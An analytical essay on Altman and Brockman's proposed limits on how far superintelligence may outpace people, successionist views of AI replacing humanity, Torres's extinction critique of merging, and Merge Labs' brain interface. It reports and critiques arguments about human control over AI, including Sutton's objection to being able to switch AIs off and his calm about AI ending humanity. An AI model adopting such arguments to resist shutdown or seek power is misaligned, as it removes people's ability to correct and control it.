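On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman turned the slogan into a proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that human control is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In their view, competition between companies drives progress and spreads power, and countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. Neither of these gives anyone a reason to stop at a safe point, so they also wanted developers to judge progress by its effect on human freedom and agency.

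They proposed two rules. The first is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", as quoted by Reece (2026) in *Today's AI safety posts*. The limits could rise as developers grew more confident in their safety methods "and as human capabilities grow". The second would require developers to show that their safeguards are good enough before passing each new capability threshold.

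Their reason for the limits is new. Altman and Brockman argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. Suppose such a system ran a country's electricity grid and never caused a blackout, but made its decisions for reasons no engineer could follow. People could not tell its good decisions from bad ones, so they would have no sensible basis for overruling it. In 2017 Altman had asked only for a team whose members care about each other, and this AI would meet that description. By 2026 he also wanted people to understand what the AI was doing.

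The 2023 plan would cap AI's yearly growth, so AI could keep pulling ahead of people indefinitely as long as it did so steadily. The proposal would instead cap the gap between them, stopping AI at a certain distance until safety methods or people improved.

Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future, and that every leading developer should be willing to promise the same. In 2023 Altman had thought it nearly impossible to stop superintelligence. The two views are consistent, since a company can refuse to build it without being able to stop others. But if stopping others is nearly impossible, one company's promise would do little to protect humanity, which explains why Altman and Brockman ask for rules that bind every developer. Without shared rules, OpenAI argues, careful companies would fall behind. It cites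 its pause in training and testing that September, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

### Perplexity as a measure

A limit on intelligence needs a way to measure it. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity, which they called OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ", as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports. Perplexity shows how well a language model predicts text. The model reads a passage it has not seen before, one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and before each token it gives a probability to everything that might come next. If it gave the tokens that really came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

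perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N)

For example, suppose a passage has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the model scores 4. It would get the same score if it had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. A better model has a lower score, and a perfect one would score 1.

Some text is very hard to predict without understanding it. For example, a model more or less has to do a long calculation to give a high probability to its last line. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that this is where modern AI's intelligence comes from. Developers train a model to predict enormous amounts of text, and their other methods mostly put the resulting intelligence to use. Eight days before the proposal, he published OpenAI's internal scores as a first step. He admitted that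 the scores would show competitors where the company stood, but thought shared safety standards were more urgent.

The outside reaction was fairly positive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, called perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several and thanked OpenAI for releasing the numbers to its own detriment. He also quotes a staff member at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, who was not sure it was the right measure for pacing AI but thought it much better than compute alone. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips, so a limit on compute would not account for a large part of their progress. Perplexity would reflect that progress, at least when the improvement is in how well a model learns to predict.

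It would miss other improvements because the score measures the base model, before the developer trains it to carry out tasks, connects it to tools or gives it hours to work on a problem. Two systems built on the same base model have the same score, even if one answers questions and the other runs a hundred copies of itself on a research project. Developers would also have to use the same passages and units of text, and keep those passages out of their training data, for their scores to be comparable.

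Another problem with a limit "relative to people" is that people are bad at this task. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues asked people to predict the next token of ordinary web text. The participants did worse than even a small version of GPT-3, a model OpenAI had released in 2020. So by perplexity, AI overtook people years before anyone thought it was getting beyond human control. Perplexity can be used to rank models, but not to measure how far a model is ahead of the people who are supposed to supervise it.

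Altman and Brockman seem to have allowed for this. Constantin reports that they think the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That is much closer to what they care about. Developers could then use perplexity to judge when a new model is enough of an advance to need fresh tests of whether people can follow its work.

### Is it a limit at all?

Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respected it, or what would happen to a developer that broke it. They left it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but did not describe how society would make that decision.

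Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, gave the proposal a single paragraph in *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), calling it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". He did not explain why, but he may have meant that every limit in the proposal can be raised. One condition for raising a limit is confidence in safety methods, and the people best placed to declare that confidence work for the companies that want to go further.

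A limit can still be a real constraint even if it can rise. A drug company cannot sell a new medicine until trials show that it is safe and works. This rule doesn't cap how many medicines the company can sell, but it keeps many off the market because outside regulators judge the trials and can punish anyone who sells without approval. Altman and Brockman's second principle has the same form but lacks the regulator, the standard of proof and the penalty, so Downes is right about the proposal as published. Adding all three could make it stricter than anything Altman had proposed before.

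Amodei published a plan with a more definite promise on the same day. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei conceded that 14 days is short, but an outsider with access to the company's records could check whether Anthropic had kept its word. Reece, a software developer, thought Amodei focused more on how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman focused more on how much smarter than people it should get. Altman and Brockman's aim is more ambitious, but their limit does not yet include a number they could exceed.

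Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocked Altman for wishing that someone would slow AI down when he runs one of the companies speeding it up. OpenAI's answer about falling behind has some merit, since a company that stopped alone would leave the decisions to less careful companies. But OpenAI could still announce a first threshold for itself and invite others to adopt it. This would commit OpenAI to little if the threshold were well beyond its current models, and it would show critics what OpenAI means by a limit.

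Mowshowitz raises a deeper objection in *Being Against Handoverism*. He argues that most AI companies know handing control to AI is a bad plan but have no better one, and that the only alternative he knows of that isn't at least as bad is not building superintelligent AI. If he is right, the gap that people could safely live with may be so small that no AI within it would count as superintelligent. Altman and Brockman accept that possibility in principle when they say they would rather never build superintelligence. They have not said what evidence would persuade them to stop.

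### The accelerationist who wants a cap

Altman defended the proposal a week later on a podcast from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, released on 6 December. He agreed with people in San Francisco who think that "we are on the eve of the singularity". He expected the next generation of models to make inventions that were previously impossible, perhaps including nanobots or a space elevator. Eighteen months earlier, he had described the singularity as happening bit by bit. He now said the strangest part of living through it was how odd time had started to feel.

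*Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) quotes Altman calling himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist", someone who wants technology to advance as fast as possible. He found it hard to support a cap but cared more about people thriving and staying in control. He was not very confident that nothing would go wrong for people if developers let recursive self-improvement run at full speed, so he expected the world to need limits on "how fast and how far that is allowed to go". *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he asked for "common limits", which fits his wish to bind every developer.

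This was more than he had asked for a week before, because it covered how fast AI improves itself as well as how far it gets ahead of people. It also qualified one of OpenAI's oldest policies, iterative deployment, which means releasing successive models so that the company and society can learn from each one. In April Altman had called this policy one of the most important things OpenAI had worked out. When asked on the podcast about Amodei's proposal to let the public use new models before developers use them for automated research, he said he shared the goal but thought limits on self-improvement were more important.

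Altman also returned to the laws of physics, which he had used in 2017 to argue that superhuman AI probably could not be stopped. He told the podcast's hosts that most things physics does not forbid will turn out to be possible. But he now proposed that people agree not to build, for a time, something he believed they could build.

Altman said the cap need not be "a forever limit" because "people will get smarter". Newsweek's quotation ends there, but an edited Chinese translation by the technology outlet APPSO (2026), *我们正处在奇点前夜*, has him explain how. In this version, he says machines could explain things more clearly to people, who are already very good at understanding things. He says the improvement might also come from major discoveries in biology, neural interfaces or something similar, and that the gap between people and AI is what matters.

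| Date | Statement | Risk and control | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2015 | *Machine intelligence*, parts 1 and 2 | Greatest threat to humanity; governments should regulate | Most optimistic long-term outcome |
| December 2017 | *The Merge* | Two species in conflict | "Probably our best-case scenario" |
| May 2023 | *Governance of superintelligence* | Limit yearly growth in capability; inspect developers | Absent |
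| June 2025 | *The Gentle Singularity* | Solve alignment, then spread access | Happens slowly; some people "plug in" |
| April 2026 | *Our principles* | Keep power out of a few hands; pause if necessary | Absent |
| June 2026 | *Built for broad benefit* | Keep humans in control; be able to slow development | Absent |
| November 2026 | *People must remain in control of the future* | Limit AI's lead over people | Limits can rise as human abilities grow |
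| December 2026 | Andreessen Horowitz podcast | Limit the speed and extent of self-improvement | Neural interfaces as one way to get smarter |

### What the cap leaves of the merge

A limit on the gap between AI and people depends on people as much as on AI. Let A be the capability of the most advanced AI that the rules allow, H the capability of people, and L the largest gap that current safety methods justify. Then

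A = H + L

The formula is this author's interpretation, since Altman and Brockman published none. If L stays the same and H rises by ten points, A can also rise by ten. In 2017 Altman presented a merge as a way to protect people from a superintelligence that was coming anyway. Under this formula, an implant that made people smarter would be a reason to allow a more powerful AI than before, so a company that wanted to build one would have a reason to hope the implant worked.

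How much a limit on the gap between AI and humans restricts AI depends on what counts as human capability. Suppose people start at 100 points and the permitted gap is 50, so that AI may reach 150. Now suppose people may count half of the AI's capability as their own, because they use it every day. The AI's maximum capability, A, is then 100 + A/2 + 50, which works out to 300. If people may count nine-tenths of it, the ceiling is 1,500. If they may count all of it, there is no ceiling, because humans and AI have merged completely and a limit on the gap between them has no meaning.

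Altman's reason for the cap rules out such generous counting, because he wants people to understand what AI is doing and predict what comes next. A manager who gets excellent advice from a chatbot but cannot tell why it is excellent has gained output but not understanding. If H means understanding, then most of what he called merging in 2017, such as phones, feeds and friendly chatbots, would not raise the cap. Clear explanations would raise it if people still understood the subject after the chatbot was switched off. A neural interface might also raise it if it improved a person's own thinking rather than just delivering answers faster.

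The limit also depends on whose capability is counted. If the standard were the most capable people alive, a few hundred early users of an implant could raise the limit for the whole world, and everyone else would face an AI much further beyond them than before. Using the average person would avoid this and suit Altman's wish to keep power out of a few hands. But enhancement would then raise the limit very slowly, because billions of people would have to become smarter first. For years, nearly all of any increase would have to come from better safety methods.

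This scheme keeps the merge idea's hope that people can be improved, but not the claim that made it distinctive. In a team where everyone cares about everyone else, neither side needs to control the other, whereas Altman now wants people to stay in charge of an AI that remains separate from them. He could reconcile the two by treating control as temporary, until people catch up and can join the machines as equals. The podcast is compatible with that reading, but the only evidence for it there is one mention of neural interfaces, in an edited translation, after better explanations and biology.

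## Is wanting a merge the same as wanting AI to replace humanity?

People who hope for a merge and successionists, who would let AI replace humanity, both predict that something smarter than present-day humans will run the future. Those who want a merge hope that people will be part of whatever comes next, while successionists are content for AI to carry on without them. The two positions are most alike when merging means uploading, because a fully uploaded population would have no living human bodies. Torres argues that Altman's merge amounts to uploading, and that Altman therefore favours human extinction.

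### What successionists believe

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. In 2025 he received the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. He set out his case for succession in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in four steps:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
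2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable". This includes augmented humans, so a successful merge would count as one form of succession. He seems not to mind much whether the successors started out as people, but for Altman that was the whole point of a merge.

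The fourth step is the weakest. Intelligence helps people gain power but does not determine who has it. The physicists who built the atomic bomb, for example, did not get to control it. Sutton could reply that people differ little in intelligence, while a superintelligence might be at least as far ahead of humans as humans are of chimpanzees, which have no say in what humans do with the forests.

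Even if all four steps are right, they show only that succession will happen. Sutton has other reasons for welcoming it. People have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and he thinks building intelligence would be a triumph of that effort. He also tries to take the point of view of the universe, and divides its history into four great stages: dust, stars, life, and now designed beings. Plants and animals make copies of themselves without knowing how they work, whereas the designer of a mind could understand it and change it on purpose. In *The future of AI*, a talk at a mathematics institute in Los Angeles, Sutton (2026) urged people to embrace AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

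Sutton told Patel that people can choose to see AIs as their offspring and be proud, or as strangers and be horrified. Patel replied that kinship is not enough, since the Nazis were human too and nobody would calmly hand power to a future generation of them. He added that a Russian who was unhappy under the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of change the revolutionaries had in mind. Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good, but warned them against feeling entitled to have it go their way because they were here first. He also said any change should be voluntary.

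It is hard to see how he could guarantee that. He argues that the most intelligent beings gain power whether or not anyone else consents. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* essay in which Sutton compares AIs to children and asks whether a parent would want a button that turns off a child who does the wrong thing. But people who had given up the power to turn AIs off would have no way to refuse a change they did not want. Asked in the same essay whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, Sutton answered that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA".

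Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research and publishing firm, wants AI to succeed humanity only if it is a "worthy successor". Sutner reports in *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* that Faggella defines this as an entity with more capability, intelligence and ability to survive than all of humanity, and "(subsequently)" more moral value. Faggella gave a different test at a symposium he held on the idea in 2025, for about 100 guests in a San Francisco mansion. He said the successor should be so powerful and wise that "you would gladly prefer that it (not humanity)" decide the future path of life, according to an extract from WIRED's report on the Center for Genetics and Society's website.

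An AI could be capable enough to meet the first part of Faggella's definition but lack the moral value he also requires. A chess program beats every grandmaster, but that gives it no more moral value than a beginner. A system might outthink and outlast humanity without having any experiences, and few people would gladly leave the future to it. An AI that killed everyone while pursuing a badly stated goal could easily be such a system. Faggella's condition is therefore demanding, and an AI that replaced humanity by accident would be unlikely to meet it.

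He does not expect people to have much control over the outcome. He thinks humanity will most likely "fade out" soon after AGI arrives, and hopes it can at least find "a nice way of bowing out". Torres notes that Google co-founder Larry Page has reportedly gone further and called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution.

*The Silicon Man*, an essay in the American technology magazine Arena, defends the fate that Altman hoped a merge would avoid. In 2014, three years before Altman used the bootloader image, Musk wrote that he hoped people were not just the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". The essayist suggests that this could be humanity's purpose, even if aliens who visited in 10,000 years found only a superintelligence where people used to live. The essayist adds that immigrants who came through Ellis Island also gave up their old world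 so that their children could have a better one.

The essayist raises an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined people learning that they had been bred as food for aliens. They would know their purpose, but few would accept it as the meaning of their lives. The essayist replies that building superintelligence is a grander purpose, and a more personal one because developers train AI on nearly everything people have written. This reply works only if the AI is worth building. The immigrants had good reason to expect that their children would live well and remember them. If superintelligence were indifferent to people and felt nothing, humanity's position would be closer to that of the people bred as food.

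### Four questions

Successionists disagree among themselves, and Altman has changed his emphasis, so the table compares them individually on the same four questions. It also includes Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who wants neither a merge nor a replacement.

| | Do people living now continue in some form? | Do they choose it? | Is a future without humans good? | Does he accept or fear human disappearance? |
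|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton | Perhaps, as augmented humans | He wants them to | It can be | Accepts it |
| Faggella | Probably not for long | He expects them to have little control | Yes, with a worthy successor | Accepts it if the successor is worthy |
| Altman, 2016–17 | Yes, by merging | Only in part, since the merge has already begun | No, a merge should prevent it | Fears it |
| Altman, 2026 | Yes, with AI as a separate helper | Yes | No | Fears it, and would forgo superintelligence to keep control |
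| Aguirre | Yes, as humans | Yes, through their governments | No | Fears it |

Altman's early position is weakest on whether people choose to merge. He thought the merge had begun with phones and social media feeds, but nobody agreed to a merge by buying a phone. Fortune (2026) describes his singularity as beginning while daily life still seems normal. Such a change may be easier to live with, but people would have no particular moment at which to accept or refuse it.

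By 2026 Altman put much more weight on choice. He wrote in May that OpenAI wanted to build tools for people, "not entities to replace them", and a month later OpenAI published a plan that ruled out "systems that replace human judgment about what matters". Torres suspects that the May post was meant to calm people who feared for their jobs. That is reasonable, since a chief executive loses nothing by posting reassurance. The later promise to give up superintelligence if it would mean humanity losing control is harder to explain this way, because it is about much more than jobs and critics can hold OpenAI to it.

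Aguirre would avoid the problem by not building superhuman general AI. *Keep the Future Human* argues that such AI would first be a second intelligent species on Earth and then a "replacement species". It might treat people well, but the future would belong to it. Aguirre thinks the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and high intelligence. A program that designs new proteins better than any chemist can be very intelligent and remain a tool, because it does only that task and doesn't act on its own. He wants companies to build tools like this and governments to forbid systems that match or exceed the best humans in all three properties.

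His plan includes hard caps on the compute that developers may use to train and run AI. The caps are an answer to Sutton's first step, because governments could enforce them through the few companies that make the specialised chips, without agreeing on how to run the world. Governments would still have to agree on the caps and keep lowering them as developers learned to do more with the same chips.

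If the plan worked, Altman's original reason for a merge would disappear, since there would be no superhuman rival to join. Aguirre also cites society's existing limits on human bioengineering as a precedent. But he would allow more independent AI once people understood how to build it safely and humanity as a whole had decided to go ahead. On the four questions, Altman in 2026 is closer to Aguirre than to Sutton. The main difference is that Altman still wants to build superintelligence, within limits, while Aguirre wants to stop well before it.

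### Torres's case that a merge means extinction

Torres sees much less distance between Altman and the successionists. The argument in Truthdig goes roughly as follows:

1. Altman expects humans and superintelligence, as two species, to fight for dominance.
2. He thinks they can avoid this only by becoming one team, which must mean one species.
3. A superintelligence cannot become a biological human, so humans would have to become digital.
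4. Digital people would be a new species.
5. If everyone became digital, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct.
6. Altman's best case is therefore human extinction.

Torres calls him a "pro-extinctionist", someone who thinks that posthuman beings should replace humanity.

The argument works best for uploading. Torres points out that uploaded minds would have no bodies, would not age and could trade memories and personality traits until the boundaries between them gradually disappeared. Biologists group organisms into species mainly by descent and reproduction, and a program running in a data centre is not an organism. If everyone on Earth uploaded and left no biological children, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct. Torres has some grounds for taking this seriously, because Altman said in 2016 that he would love to be uploaded and wrote in the 2017 essay that humans will be "the first species ever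 to design our own descendants".

The second step is the weak point. The team Altman described depends on its members caring about each other, which does not require them to be the same species. Becoming digital also would not make people the same kind of being as a superintelligence. An uploaded person would still have their memories, their fears and their love for their family. Running on silicon would not make them similar to the AI, just as being carbon-based does not make people similar to oak trees. If Altman did mean that everyone should upload, his plan would leave two very different kinds of mind competing, and they would still need to care about each other.

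If a team can include more than one species, humans don't have to become digital to belong to it. A woman with a brain interface would still have a human body and could still have human children. Torres accepts that people remain human with existing devices, including pacemakers, cochlear implants and the electrodes that ease Parkinson's disease, and distinguishes these from technologies that would turn people into something else. An interface that extended a healthy person's thinking might eventually do that, but Torres does not say at what point it would.

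Torres's treatment of chatbots raises a further difficulty. In *Truthdig*, Torres dismisses Altman's example of friendship with a chatbot because it doesn't sound like a true merge. But in *The Nation*, Torres treats AI companions, and students who leave their thinking to chatbots, as evidence that the merge is under way. The worry there is that each small step gets people used to the next one. This is a serious prediction about society that could be right whatever Altman meant in 2017, but it doesn't show that a person who confides in a chatbot is no longer human.

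Optional enhancement would not cause extinction either. If nine in ten people uploaded themselves tomorrow, more than 800 million biological humans would remain, about as many as lived in the mid-eighteenth century. The species would die out only if nearly everyone else followed, or if something happened to those who stayed biological.

Torres attributes to Altman the view that people who refuse to merge will be enslaved. Altman's 2016 remark does not support this, because it was about a future with no merge. In *The Nation*, Torres first reports the remark correctly, as describing a conflict that might end with either the AI or humans enslaved. But by the end of the article, Torres presents it as Altman's "own account" that people will be enslaved and then eliminated. The Truthdig article also says that people who don't merge will fade into a side branch of evolution. In the 2017 essay,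 that outcome was the alternative to a successful merge.

The worry about people who refuse is a fair inference from Altman's reasoning about rival species, but Torres should present it as an inference. Torres also cites Altman's "crazy uplevel" remark to *The New Yorker* as evidence of a wish for digital minds, but Altman mentioned neither uploading nor computers. He went on to hope that "the insane sci-fi future comes true for all of us", so he was talking about everyone. He gave no plan there for sharing the technology, so Torres's doubts about access still stand.

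### Would an uploaded person survive?

Even if universal uploading ended the species, it might not kill anyone. That depends on personal identity, or what makes someone the same person over time. The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, the overlapping chains of memory, intention and character that link a person's life together. The American philosopher Eric Olson argued in *The Human Animal* (1997) that each of us is a living animal, so a person survives for as long as that animal stays alive, whatever happens to its memories.

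Suppose that each week surgeons replace 1% of Anna's original brain with artificial cells that respond to every signal just as the old ones did. She talks to the surgeons throughout and notices no change. After a hundred weeks her whole brain is artificial, but the rest of her body is the same as before. The following week, the surgeons copy the state of the artificial brain to a data centre, start it running there and let her body die.

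On the psychological view, Anna survives the first hundred weeks, because each Monday she remembers Sunday, has the same plans and loves the same people. Parfit thought the cause of this continuity mattered little, so the program in the data centre would be about as good for her as ordinary survival. If the surgeons started two copies, both would remember being Anna, but they could not both be her, because they would be two people. Parfit concluded from cases like this that we should care about psychological continuity rather than identity, and Anna would have that continuity with both copies.

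Olson would also say that Anna survives the early weeks, but his reason is that the animal is still alive. It would survive even if the new cells failed to preserve her memories. The brainstem, which keeps her breathing and her heart beating, is a harder case. Once it is artificial, philosophers who think we are animals could disagree about whether Anna is still a living organism or a body that a machine keeps going. But they would agree that she dies in the final week, because the animal dies, and that the program in the data centre is someone or something else that remembers her life.

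So replacing the brain slowly matters less than it seems to. Moravec's robot surgeon worked layer by layer, which makes the process feel safe. But if Parfit is right, copying Anna's whole brain in one night would have been just as good, and if Olson is right, going slowly protects her only until her body dies.

Both views allow a person to survive with a brain interface, so neither supports the charge that this kind of merge is extinction. They differ on uploading. On Parfit's view, humanity could leave its biology behind without losing anyone. On Olson's, everyone who uploaded would die, and programs that resembled them would take their place. If Olson is right, universal uploading would be a form of replacement. The main difference from Sutton's version is that the successors would believe they were the people they had replaced.

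No experiment could settle whether a person survives uploading, because the program would report that it had survived whether or not the person had. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers in 2020, a little over half thought uploading would be death and about a quarter thought it would be survival. Altman expected his own brain to end up in the cloud, but he would survive that only if something like the psychological view is true. He can take that risk with his own life, but it would be a very large risk to take on behalf of everyone.

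### The best available outcome and the one he wants

Altman assumed that superhuman AI was coming when he called a merge the best case. People can think an outcome is the best one available without wanting it. A family whose valley is about to be flooded for a reservoir may decide moving to a new town is their best choice and still wish nobody had planned the dam. One way to tell whether they want to move is to ask if they would still go if the dam were cancelled.

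Sutton would presumably still choose succession, since he sees it as a great step for the universe, and Faggella calls a worthy successor the "moral aim" of advanced AI. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) argue instead that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve them. They think it might be useful to envisage a successor that could preserve this value and hand it down, but only if something like climate change or an incurable virus pushed humanity to the brink.

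Altman reasoned similarly in 2017, when he offered the merge as a way out of a conflict. Two years earlier he had written that people should fight their own disappearance even if evolution favoured it. He probably did want to be uploaded, though, whether or not AI made it necessary, since people do not usually say "I'd love that" about the lesser of two evils. But someone who looks forward to uploading normally expects to survive it. Torres can call him a supporter of extinction on these grounds only by counting the end of the biological species as extinction even if every person lives on.

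A better objection to Altman's talk of a best case is that he is helping to build the superhuman AI that would force the choice on people. Torres compares him to a surgeon who tells a patient that an operation will hurt but is the only way to make sure she dies young. Altman would answer that others will build superhuman AI if OpenAI does not, so people will face the same choice anyway. That defence is fair if OpenAI has little effect on when superhuman AI arrives, but it gets weaker the more the company brings the date forward.

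### Altman and the accelerationists

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that began in 2022. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who wrote under the name Beff Jezos, co-founded it. The movement's early statements of principle said it had no particular loyalty to biological life, so some of its followers are close to successionism.

Altman has enjoyed being called an accelerationist, but he has not fully accepted the accelerationist programme. In 2022 he boasted on Twitter that "you cannot outaccelerate me", as The Free Press recalls. In November 2023, two days before the board dismissed him, an interviewer asked him about the theory that he was secretly an accelerationist and that his calls for regulation were only a polite front. In The New York Times' *I Think We're Heading Toward the Best World Ever* (2023), Altman replied that he was "certainly not" in favour of "all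 gas, no brakes". He added that he thought AI was good and wanted to see it built, and that this perhaps made him an accelerationist by the standards of most people who worked on it. He also said that the most advanced systems needed regulation and that he did not think everyone would go extinct.

The Free Press also reported a source's claim that almost all of the 770 employees who threatened to quit unless Altman returned were "of the e/acc mindset". One unnamed source is weak evidence for the beliefs of 770 people, especially when many of them stood to lose money if the company collapsed.

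When Altman called himself a natural-born accelerationist in December 2026, he was arguing for limits on AI's self-improvement. He had also combined acceleration with limits in 2023, though the limits he favored then were weaker. His remarks about acceleration concern how fast AI should arrive and don't settle who should be in charge afterwards. Someone can want a cure for cancer next year and still want people to run the world permanently. A successionist like Faggella, however, has a reason to go slowly, because a successor built in a hurry is less likely to be worthy.

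## Has OpenAI put money into merging people with machines?

Yes, OpenAI announced on 15 January 2026 that it had invested in Merge Labs, a company that Altman co-founded to build brain-computer interfaces. OpenAI has not disclosed how much it invested. Merge raised $252 million in its seed round, the first big sale of shares in a young company, according to Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026).

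The other investors included Bain Capital and Gabe Newell, co-founder of the video game company Valve. Bowden (2026), in *Sam Altman’s Merge Labs Receives Backing From OpenAI*, relays a TechCrunch report that OpenAI invested the most, but The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup* says the exact sum is unknown. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Merge was aiming for a valuation of $850 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026). If Merge reached that valuation, and it included the new money, the investors together bought about 30% of the company.

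### The founders' reasons and OpenAI's

Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* gives the fullest account of Merge's origins, and its reporter met every founder except Altman. Two of them, Alex Blania and Sandro Herbig, know Altman through World, an identity-checking project that Blania runs and Altman backs. The other three are scientists. Mikhail Shapiro, a professor at Caltech, develops ways to use sound to see and control cells deep inside the body. Sumner Norman and Tyson Aflalo co-founded Forest Neurotech, a nonprofit that built ultrasound devices for imaging the brain.

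Blania told Core Memory that the idea grew out of conversations with Altman and others about AGI, which Blania thought might arrive very soon. He decided people would need a way to use such systems to become more imaginative and understand more, and that a device for this was "equally important as AGI itself". Blania and Altman have similar hopes but different arguments. Blania wants AI to enrich people's experience, whereas Altman argued in 2017 that a merge would prevent a struggle between two species.

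OpenAI's reasons for investing are more practical. *Investing in Merge Labs* (OpenAI, 2026) argues that computing becomes more powerful and useful whenever people get a more direct way to express what they want. It predicts that brain interfaces will give anyone a "natural, human-centered way" to interact with AI. OpenAI also expects to be useful to Merge, since a brain interface needs software that can work out a person's intention from weak and incomplete signals. It promised to collaborate on AI models for scientific research. The announcement doesn't mention superintelligence or avoiding conflict with it.

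Altman has said he would like "to be able to think something and have ChatGPT respond to it" (Landymore, *Sam Altman Funding Biomedical Startup to Read Human Brain Using Sound Waves*).

### How the interface would work

The electrodes in most current implants give a fast and precise signal, but only from the neurons right next to them. An implant that reads movement can't detect what the patient sees or remembers. Pushing electrodes deeper risks damaging the brain, and scar tissue can weaken the signal over time.

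Merge wants to cover far more of the brain without putting hardware into the tissue. It has released only an outline of its method, and some of the steps below are informed guesses by journalists and scientists:

1. A gene therapy gives neurons the instructions for making a new protein.
2. The protein changes the way a neuron reflects ultrasound when the neuron is active.
3. A device outside the brain tissue sends in pulses of ultrasound and records the echoes.
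4. AI software learns which patterns of echoes go with which intentions, and passes the person's request to a computer.
5. To send information back, the device focuses ultrasound on chosen neurons and makes them fire more or less often.

Ultrasound can already detect brain activity without the protein. Active neurons draw in more blood, and sound waves bouncing off the moving blood cells reveal the increase. But neurons fire within thousandths of a second, while blood flow changes over seconds. Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI sets out to compete with Neuralink's 'brain chips*, summarising an article in *Nature*, concludes that this delay makes it impossible to read a patient's intentions in real time. The protein is supposed to solve this problem by providing a more direct signal of the neurons' activity.

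Norman told Core Memory that ultrasound can image most or all of the brain and still pick out details a tenth of a millimetre across. A cube of brain tissue that wide contains dozens of neurons, so Merge would observe groups of cells over a large area, whereas a good electrode picks up a few individual cells.

The skull is another obstacle, because bone weakens and distorts sound. Caltech's *Window into the Brain* calls it the main difficulty in imaging and controlling activity across a whole human brain. *Altman’s rumored brain interface startup chases thought-to-ChatGPT dreams* (Buntz, 2025) described the then-rumoured Merge as moving away from implants that require opening the skull. But Merge's first version may still require that. According to Core Memory, the device might sit on the dura, the membrane around the brain, and only a later version might be worn outside the head.

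Delivering the genes may be even harder. Core Memory reports that no current gene therapy could spread widely enough through the brain, and that making enough of it for one adult would cost at least hundreds of thousands of dollars. The usual carrier is a harmless virus called AAV. In *Sonogenetics Offers Promise to Startup Neurotech Firms* (Rice, 2025), the biologist Logan Thrasher Collins estimates that neurons keep making the new protein for years after AAV delivers the genes. That would spare patients frequent treatment, but it would be awkward in a consumer product, because someone who regretted the purchase and had the device removed would still have the protein in their neurons for years. A second dose, perhaps for an improved protein, might fail if the immune system had learned to attack the virus.

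Genes might also help with the last step. In sonogenetics, scientists give selected neurons a channel that opens under pressure, so ultrasound affects those neurons more than their neighbours. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that Merge has hinted at using sonogenetics. Collins points out that these channels generally respond more slowly than the light-sensitive ones many laboratories use, which would limit how quickly a machine could send information to a brain.

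### What works so far

The best published evidence for reading intentions with ultrasound comes from monkey experiments that Norman helped to lead before Merge existed. The monkeys planned a movement towards one of eight targets in a circle, and a computer predicted the direction from changes in blood flow. Caltech's *Ultrasound Enables Less Invasive Brain–Machine Interfaces* gives an average error of less than 40 degrees. Random guessing would be off by 90 degrees on average, and neighbouring targets were 45 degrees apart, so the computer usually picked the right target or one close to it. The system also worked from day to day without recalibration. But a choice among eight directions conveys at most three bits of information, which is far from sharing a thought.

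In September 2026, Merge licensed ultrasound chips from the American company Butterfly Network. Butterfly Network will receive upfront payments, further payments when Merge reaches agreed milestones, and royalties on any future sales (Butterfly Network, 2026). Merge will use no other company's ultrasound chips, and plans to develop its own interface technology on top of them. The agreement gives Merge a supplier for its research, but it is not evidence that the interface works. The announcement describes no finished device and no results in people.

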